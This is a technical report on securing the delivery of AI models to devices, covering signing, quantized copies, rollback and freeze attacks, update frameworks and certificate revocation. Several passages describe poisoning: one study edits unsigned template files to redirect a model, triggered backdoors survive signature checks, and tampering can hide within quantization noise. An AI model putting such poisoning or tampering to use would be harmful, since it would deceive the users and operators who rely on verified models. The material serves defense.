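Publishers have made more progress in signing models than users have in checking them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centers load models, found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but checking a model on its way to the server remained a manual step. Red Hat sells a tool that checks the model before a server program starts, provided the administrator has labeled the program for it. Data centers have professional administrators and plenty of computing power, so small device makers are unlikely to be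 far ahead.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes it as common practice to sign a model's weights but not its templates and other supporting files, which developers often edit later. An attacker can then change what the model receives with each request without altering any signed file. The study's attack depended on this gap and would have failed if the signature had covered the whole release and the system had checked it at the time of use. OMS can cover everything in the folder, but the publisher has to include the templates, and the developer has to sign again after editing them.

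### Compressed copies

Devices often run a different version of a model from the one its producer signed. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits into the memory of a laptop or phone. This changes the weight files, so the original signature no longer matches. DashCamNet raises a similar problem because it comes in a general exchange format, and developers usually convert it for the chip in their product.

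Whoever converts the model can sign the result. On public hubs, this person is often a volunteer with no connection to the producer. The volunteer's signature would prove who made the copy, but not that the copy is faithful to the original, because someone who had hidden a harmful change in it could also sign it.

An outsider could settle the question by repeating the conversion and comparing the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this is possible for GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. The study covered the 200 most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

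That result is less serious than it sounds. GGUF has no field for the software environment in which the publisher converted the model, so no collection could have passed based on the information in its files alone. Liu and Tsai found no complete record on the models' web pages either. However, the original weights and any calibration data used to guide the conversion appeared to be available for 148 of the 198. At least three files could be reproduced exactly by guessing the environment.

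The missing details can be small. When Liu and Tsai checked a 4-bit copy of IBM's Granite-4.2-3b using only what the model's page stated, 263 of the 363 blocks of weights matched. The publisher had stored some blocks at a higher precision than the named setting implies. Once Liu and Tsai used the publisher's precision for each block, all 363 matched exactly.

The type of processor can also affect the stored weights. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds slightly differently from two separate steps. With this feature turned off, two different types of computer produced identical files in the main experiment. The model's error score rose by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error.

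Exact agreement matters because an attacker could hide tampering among harmless rounding differences. In one set of tests, Liu and Tsai couldn't reliably distinguish random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights from such differences. Their statistical test also failed to detect a carefully targeted change. They therefore recommend that whoever converts a model sign a record of the original weights, settings, calibration data and software environment, so that others can repeat the conversion.

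Phone makers can avoid this problem for their built-in models because they convert the models themselves and can sign the converted files before sending them to phones. The problem is more relevant to app developers who pick a ready-made copy from a public hub.

### Apple's sealed disk images

Apple doesn't rely on OMS for its own models. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* examined the startup log of a Mac running macOS 15.5 (2025). The Mac loaded 23 sealed disk images, which Apple calls cryptexes, for Apple Intelligence, totaling 7.2 GB. A disk image is a file that contains a complete file system. One held a list of trusted certificates. The names of the others refer to a language model with 3 billion parameters, to tasks such as proofreading and replying to mail, and to safety filters.

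The images are stored outside the signed system volume, so the seal on that volume doesn't protect them. Each image has its own seal. For each of the 23 images in turn, the Mac checked a signed manifest that describes the image, compared the root hash of the image's file system with the expected value, and only then attached the image to the rest of the storage.

The whole process took 0.78 seconds. To read all 7.2 GB in that time, the Mac would have needed to read more than 9 GB per second. A root hash makes this unnecessary because, as with the hash trees on Android, a system can check the root at startup and each block when it reads it. The published log entries cover only the startup, so they don't show whether or when the Mac checked individual blocks afterward.

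An OMS signature is less suited to this kind of checking. It lists a hash for each file or for each large portion of a file (1 GB by default), so a device would have to hash up to 1 GB to verify a few kilobytes. A hash tree works better for a model that the device reads in small parts, but OMS works well for checking a complete model after a download, and device makers can use both. CoSAI recommends checking once after the download and again just before loading the model into memory. Neither check detects changes that an attacker makes in memory afterward.

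### Google's built-in model

According to jetstream.blog, the AICore app, which runs Gemini Nano, comes through Google Play. Like every Android app, it has a signature that the phone checks at installation. The phone downloads the model files separately, through an open-source program called Private Compute Services.

This arrangement is older than Gemini Nano. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a way for Android to process sensitive data, such as messages and microphone audio, without giving the features that use it unrestricted internet access. Features like automatic captions could still receive new models through Private Compute Services. Outsiders can read that program's code to see what kinds of requests it permits.

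The route protects privacy, but it doesn't prove that a model is authentic. Someone who took control of the download server could send an altered model by the same route. The phone needs a signature or a trusted hash to detect this. Google's developer guides describe the route in much more detail than that check. Unlike the operator of an open hub, Google controls the model, the server and the software that receives the files, so it can build in a check without a public standard.

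### Models that apps bring with them

An app developer can put a model inside the app. On Android, the app's signature then also covers the model, and the phone verifies both when it installs the app. The developer has to release a new version of the app to change the model, and users have to download the model even if they never use it.

Google offers an alternative called AI packs. According to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, developers package models separately and choose whether Google Play delivers them with the app, immediately afterward, or when the app requests them. Developers can also send different models to different devices, such as a larger one to phones with at least 6 GB of memory. Packs that arrive with the app are part of its installation and have the same protection as the app.

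The app's signature gives much weaker protection to packs that arrive after the phone has checked the app. The developer signs the complete bundle when uploading it, so Google Play can confirm where the packs came from before delivering them. Google's *Play Asset Delivery* warns that the app can write to the downloaded files, although developers should treat them as read-only because later updates depend on them. A bug in the app could therefore damage or replace a model after delivery. A developer who wants to be sure that the model is unchanged needs the app to check it when loading it.

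Google Play also limits a pack to 1,500 MB after compression. *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026) reports that one of Google's own Gemma models exceeded this limit. A developer whose model is too large has to split it, deliver it from another server or choose a smaller model.

No Android signature covers a model that an app downloads from the developer's own server. An encrypted connection prevents others from changing the file in transit, but it doesn't help if an attacker has replaced the file on the server. The developer can include the model's hash in the app, so that the app's signature indirectly covers the model, but then every new model requires a new version of the app. Alternatively, the developer can include a public key in the app and sign each model with the matching private key. The developer can then replace the model without updating the app, but has another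 private key to protect.

Either method works against a compromised server, but not against an owner with full administrator rights, who can change the app and remove the check. *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (2021) points out that such an owner can also copy a downloaded model out of the app's private folder, and proposes encrypting the model. Encryption makes copying harder, but a developer who wants to detect changes still needs a hash or signature.

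Apple's servers encrypt the models and other files that the company delivers for app developers, and Apple gives the key only to devices that can prove they are genuine Apple products. If someone alters the data on its way to the device, decryption fails. An Apple engineer explained this system in *Security architecture and asset protection for Apple-hosted Background Assets*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The engineer described protection during delivery, so a developer who is worried about later changes should still have the app verify the model before loading it.

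### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies the signer and the files, but it can't show whether the model behaves well. If a camera's model regularly mistakes bicycles for motorcycles, its maker can still sign it, and every camera will correctly report that the model is authentic. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can add signed test results, but the signature on those proves only who published them, so users know whom to stop trusting if the results turn out to be false.

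A signature check also passes if the model was poisoned before it was signed. Poisoning means manipulating a model or its training data so that the model misbehaves, often only in response to a particular trigger. Sharif, in a proposal to the IETF, an internet standards body, notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but covers neither the origin of the training data nor the model's answers. To reduce the risk, a producer has to protect the training process and test the finished model.

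In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used software package for image recognition. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious versions came from the project's own release system and carried valid attestations, which accurately recorded that origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those versions had no attestations. The difference didn't protect people who had installed the first versions, but it helped investigators work out how the attackers had published each batch.

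A valid signature also does not show that a model is current. If NVIDIA corrected a flaw in DashCamNet, a dashboard camera that checks only signatures would still accept the old version.

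## How a device tells a current version from an old one

The signature on a flawed model stays valid indefinitely, even after the maker has fixed the flaw. Suppose version 5 of a dashboard camera's model misses cyclists at night, and the maker has released version 6 to replace it. To reject version 5, the camera needs newer information from the maker or a reliable record of the versions it has already installed.

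### Rollback and freeze

If the camera already runs version 6, an attacker has to make it reinstall version 5 to exploit the flaw, which is called a rollback. If it still runs version 5, the attacker only has to keep it there, which is called a freeze. The Update Framework is a specification for protecting software updates, and *Security*, part of its documentation, describes a freeze as an attacker repeatedly presenting files that the device has already seen. The camera checks for updates on schedule and receives correctly signed answers, but nothing in them shows that a newer version exists.

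A rollback can make a temporary break-in permanent. The Android Open Source Project gives the example of an attacker who exploits a kernel bug but would lose control when the phone restarts. Before the restart, the attacker installs an older version of Android with more known flaws. The phone accepts the older version when it restarts because the manufacturer signed it. The attacker then uses one of the old flaws to gain control that survives later restarts, and with that control can also turn off updates.

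Devices that have been offline for a long time face a mixture of the two attacks, which the IETF's *RFC 9124*, a 2022 document on firmware updates for connected devices, treats as a separate threat. For example, a spare camera may have spent a year in a drawer with version 3 installed. If an attacker offers it version 5, which is also outdated, comparing the two versions won't stop the camera from installing it, because 5 is higher than 3.

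### Version counters on Android

Android's defense against rollback is a counter, the rollback index in VBMeta's signed description of the partitions. The manufacturer raises it when it fixes security flaws. The phone separately stores the highest index it has accepted so far. A phone may have several of these numbers, because an organization that signs its own partition also has its own index. The Android Open Source Project states the rule for all of them:

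```
rollback_index[n] >= stored_rollback_index[n]   for every n
```

A locked phone rejects new software if any index in it is lower than the stored number in the same position. Equal numbers pass, so a manufacturer can give two versions the same index and let phones move freely between them, for example when a release only changes the wallpaper.

The stored numbers need better protection than ordinary files, because an attacker who controls Android could otherwise overwrite a stored 43 with 0 and then install any older version. Manufacturers therefore have to use storage that is at least tamper-evident, meaning that the bootloader can detect a change made from within the operating system. If it detects one, reading the number produces an error instead of a false value.

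Unlocking or relocking the bootloader resets all the stored indexes to zero. Someone holding the phone can therefore get around the index check by unlocking the phone, though this also erases the owner's data. On an unlocked phone, the bootloader doesn't have to check the indexes.

The counter works only if the manufacturer uses it. Android's build system sets the index to 0 by default, and if every version has index 0, the phone will accept any of them. Android's *Device Integrity*, from an earlier edition of the rules for phone makers, requires rollback protection for Android's own partitions but only recommends it for other components with permanent firmware, such as the modem and the camera. A phone that followed only the mandatory rules might therefore accept last year's modem firmware even if it refused last year's Android.

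### When the stored number should rise

On a phone with two slots, it matters when the counter is raised, because the old system has to remain usable in case an update fails. In the Android documentation's example, slot A has the indexes [42, 101] and slot B has [43, 103]. Suppose A contains the system the phone has been using and B contains the update.

Both slots can start only if the stored numbers are at most [42, 101]. If the phone stored [43, 103], slot A would fail the check because 42 is lower than 43 and 101 is lower than 103. The phone should therefore raise the stored numbers only after it has confirmed that the update works.

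| Moment | Stored numbers | Can slot A start? | Can slot B start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First start of the update | [42, 101] | Yes | Yes |
| Android marks slot B as successful | [42, 101] | Yes | Yes |
| Next start from slot B | [43, 103] | No | Yes |

If the phone raised the numbers before slot B first started, a faulty update could disable the phone. Suppose the new system crashes during startup. The bootloader tries slot A but rejects it because its indexes are now too low. The old system is intact and correctly signed, but the phone has no system it will start and has to go into repair mode.

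Waiting also gives an attacker time to return the phone to slot A, because in the sequence above the phone doesn't raise the numbers until the first restart after the update has succeeded. That restart could be weeks away if the owner rarely restarts the phone, so a manufacturer might ask the owner to restart once more after an urgent security update.

Some operating systems let users go back to the previous version even when the new one works. For these, the Android documentation recommends storing the highest numbers that still allow every usable slot to start, which means taking the lower number in each position. If slot A has [42, 101] and slot B has [43, 103], the phone stores [42, 101]. If slot A had [42, 105] instead, the phone would store [42, 103]. The bootloader has to verify all the slots at every start to calculate this, which can slow startup.

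A counter works without a network or a clock, but it can't reveal a freeze. A phone that stores [42, 101] and runs a system with [42, 101] passes the check even if the manufacturer has since released ten newer versions.

### Metadata that expires

To detect a freeze, a device needs a signed statement of what is current, and that statement must expire. The Update Framework (TUF) is built on this idea. Its developers began work in late 2009, after two of them found security flaws in all the popular package managers for Linux. TUF gives an updater a safe way to find out which files are current and download them, but it doesn't install them.

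The framework divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The roles sign metadata, which describes the files to be installed, and every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file that devices may install | Offline |
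| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current targets files | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | On a server |

A camera maker would sign a new targets file for each new model, perhaps once a month. The server would sign a new timestamp file perhaps every day, even if nothing had changed. This requires keeping the timestamp key on a server, where it is easier to steal, but that key can't be used to approve a model. Each role can also require signatures from several keys, so that one stolen key isn't enough to sign for that role.

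When the camera looks for a new model, its update program goes through these steps:

1. It records the time and uses it for every expiry check in this session, so that metadata can't expire halfway through.
2. It downloads any newer root files, one version at a time. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys must have signed each one. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new ones. The program then checks that the latest root file hasn't expired.
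3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry date. Its version number must not be lower than that of the stored copy, and neither may the snapshot number it lists. If the timestamp file is the same version as before, there is nothing new and the session ends.
4. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the hash in the timestamp file. No targets file may have a lower version number than before or have disappeared from the list.
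5. It downloads the targets file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
6. It downloads the model and compares its hash with the one in the targets file.

The version numbers in steps 2 to 5 prevent rollback, and expiry dates limit how long an attacker can freeze a device on an old version. The snapshot prevents a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines genuine files that were never current at the same time.

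The device records the highest version listed in any targets file it has received, even if it has not installed that version. A camera that runs version 5 but has received the targets file for version 7 will therefore refuse an older targets file that lists version 6. If the camera recorded only the version it had installed, it would accept version 6.

If an attacker sends the timestamp file that the camera already has, the version numbers compared in step 3 are equal, and the specification's procedure ends the session without an error before checking whether the file has expired. The specification also has a general rule that clients must not trust expired files, but a program that followed only the steps could miss the freeze until the root file expired. An updater should therefore also check the expiry date of its stored timestamp file.

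An attacker can also misuse version numbers to block updates. In a fast-forward attack, someone who has stolen the timestamp key signs a file with a very high version number, such as 4,000,000,000. Cameras that accept it will reject the maker's genuine files as rollbacks. To recover, the maker issues a new root file with a new timestamp key. When a camera detects the new key, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, so it can accept lower version numbers again.

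Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular signing by far the most controversial part of the framework, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The signing also has to be kept up, because if the signing server fails unnoticed, every device will eventually refuse to update. A freeze is hard to carry out against a camera that downloads directly from its maker over an encrypted connection, but easier when files come through a mirror, a local cache or a server that an attacker has taken over.

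### Two repositories for vehicles

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, from different suppliers. One may control the brakes and another the door locks, and the software versions they need often differ even between two cars of the same model. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, uses the same four roles but requires two separate repositories.

The Image repository contains all the software and its metadata. People control it and change it fairly rarely. The Director repository is automated. It looks up each car in a database, selects the version each control unit should install, and signs instructions for that car. A control unit that performs full verification installs software only if the metadata from both repositories matches.

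An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore choose only from software that the Image repository has also approved. That could include an old version with a known flaw. To prevent the attacker from installing it, Uptane recommends adding a release counter to each image's metadata in both repositories. The control unit compares the two counters and rejects the image if its counter is lower than the previous image's. The attacker can't change the counter in the Image repository's metadata without that repository's keys.

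The release counter doesn't prevent a freeze by the same attacker. A hijacked Director can sign fresh instructions every day that list only the software already in the car. In the ordinary procedure, the control unit then ends its update check without consulting the Image repository. Manufacturers can have cars check that repository's root metadata even when no update is due, but this reveals a change of keys, not a new version of the brake controller software.

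Some control units have too little memory or processing power for full verification. Uptane lets them check only the time and the Director's targets file, while a more capable unit, called the Primary, performs the full check and passes on the files. If an attacker controlled both the Director and the Primary, the smaller unit would have no independent way to recognize an old version. Uptane assumes that attackers may compromise either of the two repositories, but not both. It also assumes that, within one car, they may compromise either a Primary or one of the units it passes files to, but not both.

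The standard also helps the manufacturer detect problems. Each control unit reports its installed software, the latest time it could verify, and a nonce or counter that prevents anyone from replaying an old report. If a car keeps reporting the same old version and a time months in the past, the manufacturer can investigate even if the car has reported no error. Control units also have to monitor download speed, because an attacker can delay an update almost indefinitely by sending it very slowly.

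### Manifests for small devices

Small devices such as temperature sensors may lack the space to store four kinds of metadata. The IETF's format for these devices, SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), puts the essential information into one signed manifest, which specifies the software, the devices it is for and how to install it.

*CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) requires every manifest to have a sequence number, and a device must reject any manifest with a lower number than its current one. If the newest software fails, the maker's policy may allow the device to go back to the next newest. A maker that allows this has to avoid raising the stored number too early, as on Android. For especially sensitive software, such as code in a protected area of the processor, Moran and colleagues suggest that refusing to start may be safer than returning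 to an older version.

A maker may use the time of signing, in seconds, as the sequence number. This is convenient when several teams publish software for the same device, because they don't need to agree on who gets the next number. The IETF says devices must treat this value only as a counter, not as a time. Unlike a plain counter, this method depends on the signing computer's clock. If the clock is a year fast, devices that install the resulting release will reject every correctly numbered release for the next year.

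SUIT handles expiry separately, in the IETF's *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests*. A "use before" condition makes a device reject a manifest after a given time, which protects the camera in the drawer if it has a reliable clock. An earlier draft of the extensions makes them optional for both devices and manifests, so support for SUIT doesn't guarantee protection against a freeze. Neither the extensions nor the main manifest document was a finished standard in September 2026. According to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, the main document was waiting for another document it refers to, and the extensions were still under review.

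When a device comes back online after a long time, the safeguard the IETF recommends depends on who the attacker is. If the threat comes from the network, the device can show the manifest's expiry date and ask its user to confirm the installation. If the user is the attacker, the device should check with a trusted server instead. When a company stops supporting a product, the last version should have no expiry date, or the remaining devices would eventually be unable to reinstall it.

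### How long a freeze can last

A maker can calculate in advance how long an attacker could hide a new version. Suppose a server signs a timestamp file on Monday at noon, and the file is valid for seven days. One minute later, the maker releases version 6. An attacker who has recorded the noon file blocks anything newer from reaching a camera. If the camera's clock is correct, it accepts the noon file until noon the following Monday. If the clock is two hours slow, the camera accepts the file until 2 p.m. that day.

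```
longest unnoticed freeze = lifetime of the metadata + delay of the clock
                         = 7 days + 2 hours
```

This is the worst case. If version 6 came out on Thursday at noon, Monday's file could hide it for only four days and two hours. A camera that checks the date once a day may take up to another day to notice the file has expired.

A shorter file lifetime reduces how long an attacker can keep a device on an old version, but it also makes the device less tolerant of clock errors and server outages. If the server signs a new file every day and each file is valid for seven days, a genuine file may have little more than six days left when a camera receives it. A camera whose clock is more than six days fast may therefore reject genuine files. If the server misses a signing, the maker has six days to repair it before the last file expires.

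| Lifetime | New file every | Clock slow by | Longest unnoticed freeze | Margin for a fast clock or a broken server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 hours | 5 minutes | 1 day and 5 minutes | 18 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 2 hours | 7 days and 2 hours | 6 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 3 days | 33 days | 23 days |

The seven-day row looks like a sensible compromise for most consumer devices. A server outage over a long weekend does no harm, and many owners take much longer than a week to install an update anyway.

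The calculation fails if the clock error has no limit. Some inexpensive devices reset their clocks to a factory date whenever they lose power. If that date is in 2024, a file that expires in December 2026 will seem valid for years, and an attacker can extend the freeze by switching the power off and on. The Update Framework lists wrong clocks among its open questions.

It also assumes that the attacker can't sign timestamp files. Someone who stole the timestamp key could sign a fresh file every day that refers to the same old snapshot, and the freeze would last until the snapshot file expired. If snapshots expire after 90 days, the freeze could last that long plus the clock's delay. The maker can end the attack sooner by replacing the key, but only on cameras that receive the new root file.

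Expiry lets the camera detect a freeze but doesn't end it, because an attacker who controls the camera's only connection can still block version 6. The framework lets the updater's developers decide how the camera should respond. For a camera, a warning on the owner's phone is probably better than switching off the model.

### Apple's live authorization

Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that Apple devices must get a server's permission for every system update. The device sends the server a hash of each part of the system it is trying to install, its chip's unique number, and a nonce. The server compares the hashes with those of the versions that Apple currently permits. If they match, the server adds the chip's number and signs the result. When the device starts, it checks that the signature comes from Apple and matches both the installed software and its own chip.

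To withdraw an old version, Apple stops signing it. An attacker may have a perfect copy of last year's iOS, but Apple's server won't authorize its installation. An authorization for one iPhone doesn't work on another because the chip numbers differ, and an attacker can't reuse an old authorization because it contains an old nonce. This also protects a device that has been sitting in a drawer. Even if it has no record of the newest version, it can install only what Apple permits on that day.

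A Mac set to Full Security accepts only versions that Apple is still signing. The owner can choose a less strict setting, which doesn't guarantee this.

The drawback is that nobody can update an Apple device without a connection to Apple. A school can store the large update files on a local Mac to save bandwidth, but each iPad still has to contact Apple's servers before installing them. If the servers were unavailable for a day, devices would keep working but couldn't update. If Apple shut them down permanently, an owner couldn't reinstall the system after a storage fault, even with a complete copy of it.

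Live authorization also requires keeping a signing key on a server that is always online. The Update Framework avoids this for any role that can approve files for installation. Apple's method controls old versions more tightly, but it makes the authorization server a more valuable target for attackers.

Apple's server prevents iPhones from returning to old software, but it doesn't force an iPhone already running an old version to update. The phone can check the stored signature by itself each time it starts, without new permission from the server, so an attacker who blocks its connection can keep it on that version.

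### Rules for model files

Android's rollback indexes apply only to partitions, so a phone can have the newest system and an outdated model.

Some model signatures include the time of signing, but that time doesn't show whether the model is still the current version. *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices*, a post by Thistle, a company that sells update software, describes a signature that covers the model file's hash and the time of signing. The device verifies this signature each time an application starts. The post's example is timestamped December 5, 2025. If the check succeeds today, it shows that the file is intact and that somebody with the right key signed it on that date. The signature would be the same even if the maker had replaced the model the next day.

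A device can't rely on an age limit to tell whether a model is current. A camera that rejected models more than six months old would reject a good model that hadn't needed changes, but would accept one that the maker signed on Tuesday and withdrew on Wednesday. The signing time is useful only if the device compares it with either a stored value from an earlier model or a recent statement from the maker.

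The model check that Thistle describes has neither a version counter nor an expiry date. A maker using a similar method could prevent rollback by making each device store the latest timestamp it has accepted and reject anything earlier. A counter is safer, since it doesn't depend on the signing computer's clock.

The maker of a model needs to sign each release together with its number, the model's name and the type of device it is for. The device needs to store the number of the latest release that has worked and refuse any release with a lower one. Without the name and device type, a device might compare unrelated release numbers, such as release 12 of a small model for older phones and release 3 of a large model for newer phones.

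One release number should cover all of the model's files. If each file had its own counter, an attacker could keep one file at an old version while the others were updated.

The device should raise its stored number only when it no longer needs the old model. For Gemini Nano, that could be when AICore deletes the old files, which can take up to three days. If the old model has a dangerous flaw, the maker may prefer to raise the number at once and accept that some devices will have no model if the new one fails. This risk is easier to accept than it would be with an operating system, because a device without a model can still start and download another.

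Makers sometimes need to return to an older model. If release 7 turns out to be worse than release 6, the maker can sign the release 6 files again as release 8. Devices will accept them as new, and any device that has installed release 8 will reject release 7 because its number is lower.

Someone who can replace the model must not be able to change the stored number. A phone maker could keep the number with the rollback indexes in tamper-evident storage, where Android Verified Boot can also protect other named values. An app developer has no access to that storage, but can build the lowest acceptable release number into the app, where the app's signature protects it, and raise it with app updates.

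To limit a freeze, the maker should put the expiry date in a small separate statement rather than in the model's own signature. The statement might read "release 8 is current for this camera until December 12". It is only a few hundred bytes, so cameras can download a new one every day without downloading the model again. If the model itself had an expiry date, the maker would have to sign unchanged files repeatedly, and a camera that was offline during a long trip through the mountains could lose a working model.

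Live authorization would work for models too. Before installing a model, a phone could send the model's hash and a nonce to the maker's server and wait for a signed answer. The load would be manageable even for a large company. If all 140 million devices with Gemini Nano asked once within a week, the server would have to sign about 230 answers per second on average. For a small camera maker, the harder part is keeping the server running for as long as customers use the cameras.

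### Choosing among the three

| | Version counter | Expiring metadata | Live authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Return to a version below the stored number | A freeze that goes unnoticed for longer than the metadata's lifetime | Installation of any version the signer no longer permits |
| What it misses | A freeze, or an outdated version that is still newer than the installed one | An old version whose metadata hasn't expired yet, unless the device also compares version numbers | An old version that is already installed |
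| What it needs | Storage that an attacker can't secretly change | A fairly accurate clock and regular signing | A connection and a working server at each installation |
| What can break | The device can't return to its old version if the number rises too early | Updates stop if the clock is far too fast or the signing server fails | Nobody can install anything if the server is unavailable |

A camera that connects to the internet every day can combine a counter with a statement that expires after a week. The counter still prevents rollback if the camera loses its connection or its clock is wrong. A sensor with no clock can at least keep a counter, and its maker can require it to get a live answer from a server before accepting its first update after a long time offline.

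## Revoked keys, expired certificates and offline devices

Version counters and expiring metadata let a maker retire an old release, but they rely on the signing key staying secret. A thief who copies the private key for a camera's model can sign a harmful model and number it release 9. A camera that runs release 8 will accept it as an update. The maker then has to revoke the key, which means withdrawing trust in it before it expires.

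### Four ways to withdraw trust

A certificate authority, the organization that issues certificates, can publish a revocation list. This is a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates the authority has withdrawn and the date by which it will publish the next list. Devices download the list regularly and reject the certificates on it.

In an online status query, the device asks a server about one certificate and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer can be minutes old, while a revocation list may be a week old. A nonce in the query rules out replayed answers.

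Short-lived certificates largely replace revocation. If a certificate lasts one day, the authority can decline to renew it, and a thief can use the stolen key for a day at most. This protects connections well, but it doesn't withdraw software already signed, so a harmful model that the thief signed that day may still be on devices years later.

A list of forbidden versions names the software instead of the key, so it can block one flawed program without blocking hundreds of good ones signed with the same key. Microsoft (2025) describes how PC firmware holds a list of trusted signers, called DB, and a list of revoked software and signers, called DBX. Microsoft adds new revocations to DBX, but anyone who holds a Key Enrollment Key (KEK) for the PC, such as its manufacturer, can change both lists.

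| Method | What a device does when it can't reach the server |
|---|---|
| Revocation list | It uses its stored list until that expires, and misses later revocations |
| Online status query | It reuses a recent answer if it has one, and otherwise has to refuse or go ahead unchecked |
| Short-lived certificate | It accepts the certificate until the end date, but can't renew its own |
| Forbidden versions | It keeps blocking everything on its stored list, and misses later additions |

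A device that stays offline long enough will have no current information under any of these methods. If it keeps running anyway, an attacker with a stolen key can keep using that key by blocking the device's connection. If it refuses to run, an attacker can shut it down by blocking its connection, and a broken server can shut down every device at once.

The better choice depends on how much harm stopping the model would do. A phone that can't summarize messages for an afternoon is a nuisance, but a driver-assistance camera that stops recognizing pedestrians whenever the car enters a tunnel is probably more dangerous than one with a revoked certificate. Makers can also treat installation and operation differently. Refusing to install a new model without a status check does little harm because the old model still works, whereas refusing to start the installed model leaves the device without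 one. For most edge devices, it makes sense to require a status check at installation and be more lenient afterward.

### Why a signature can outlive its certificate

A certificate usually expires after months or years, but a camera may run the same model for a decade. If the camera rejected every signature whose certificate had expired, a good model would stop working on an arbitrary date.

A trusted timestamp lets a device accept a model's signature after the maker's certificate has expired. When the maker signs a model, its software sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service with an accurate clock. The service adds the time and signs the result, which the maker stores next to the model's signature. If the maker's certificate is valid throughout 2026 and the timestamp says June 10, 2026, a camera checking the model in 2030 can verify that the signature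 existed while the certificate was valid. The camera doesn't need the current date, because it compares the signed timestamp with the signed dates in the certificate. Sigstore's public log provides the same kind of evidence for its ten-minute certificates.

Timestamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. If the maker discovers that a thief copied its key on September 1, it can revoke the certificate as of that date. Cameras then still accept the model signed in June but reject anything signed later. Without timestamps, the maker would have to withdraw all its models or none. The date must come from outside the signer's own computer, because a thief with the key can write any date.

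Expiry dates can also cause failures. Ledkov (2023), in *PKCS7*, reported that Linux would not start a new kernel from a running one because the developers' test key had expired. The signing tool had recorded the signing time, which Linux found was outside the certificate's validity period. PC firmware generally ignores that time, so Ledkov suggested leaving it out of the signature.

### What a device needs to judge the time

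A device needs the current time to tell whether a revocation list or a server's certificate has expired. Many devices keep time while off with a quartz clock that runs on a small battery. The clock drifts by roughly ten minutes a year, which hardly matters for certificates. A dead battery is a bigger problem, because the clock then restarts at a fixed date.

Suppose a camera restarts on December 5, 2026, and its clock shows January 1, 2024. The camera manufacturer's server has a certificate issued in 2026, which seems not yet valid, so the camera won't connect to the server and can't get the correct time from it. A certificate that expired in 2025 also seems valid again. If the camera gets the time from a server that doesn't sign its responses, an attacker on the network can set the camera's date.

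The camera can partly fix this by saving the time regularly and never setting its clock to before the last saved time. If it last saved the time on June 10, its clock would be 178 days slow instead of almost three years. To get the exact time, the camera can send a nonce to a time server and receive a signed reply containing the time and the nonce. The camera can verify the reply without knowing the date if its firmware contains the server's public key and sets no expiry date for that key.

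The reference code for UEFI, the standard for PC firmware, avoids the problem by deliberately ignoring expiry dates. It does so because firmware has no reliable clock early in startup, according to notes distributed with QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. Some manufacturers may have written their firmware differently. The timestamps on changes to DB and DBX also serve as counters. A PC replaces either list only if the new timestamp is later than the last one, according to a participant in a Microsoft forum.

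### Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates

The certificates that Windows PCs had used for Secure Boot since 2011 began to expire in 2026. According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, an IT company, this affected all Windows systems released since 2012 except 2025 Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft's support pages don't give the number of affected devices.

| Certificate | Expired in 2026 | What Microsoft used it to sign |
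|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | June 24 | Changes to DB and DBX |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | June 27 | Other companies' bootloaders, and firmware on add-on cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | October 19 | The Windows bootloader |

Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) reported on November 11 that no PCs had stopped booting, even after the last of the three expiry dates. But Microsoft has signed nothing with the old Windows certificate since October 19, so a PC without the 2023 replacement keeps the last bootloader signed under the old one and gets no more fixes for it.

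Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) confirms that such a PC also gets no further changes to DBX, so it stops receiving revocations. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a bootloader next month, Microsoft can block that bootloader on updated PCs, but the others will still start it. An outdated PC's protection therefore declines gradually, and its owner may not notice.

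Ordinary Windows updates still install on these PCs. In June, Microsoft (2026) expected that feature updates, the larger releases that add functions to Windows, would install too. But Digital Matters, citing a Microsoft notice of October 22, reports that future major releases will not install.

Most PCs receive the 2023 certificates through Windows Update. Microsoft's *Updates and announcements* (2026) dates the first group of "High Confidence" devices to January and more to February. Microsoft had reason to be careful, as Windows Latest (2026) reports that HP's firmware updates in April caused startup failures on some business laptops and workstations when they tried to apply the new certificates. Other machines repeatedly prompted users for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. HP later published corrected firmware.

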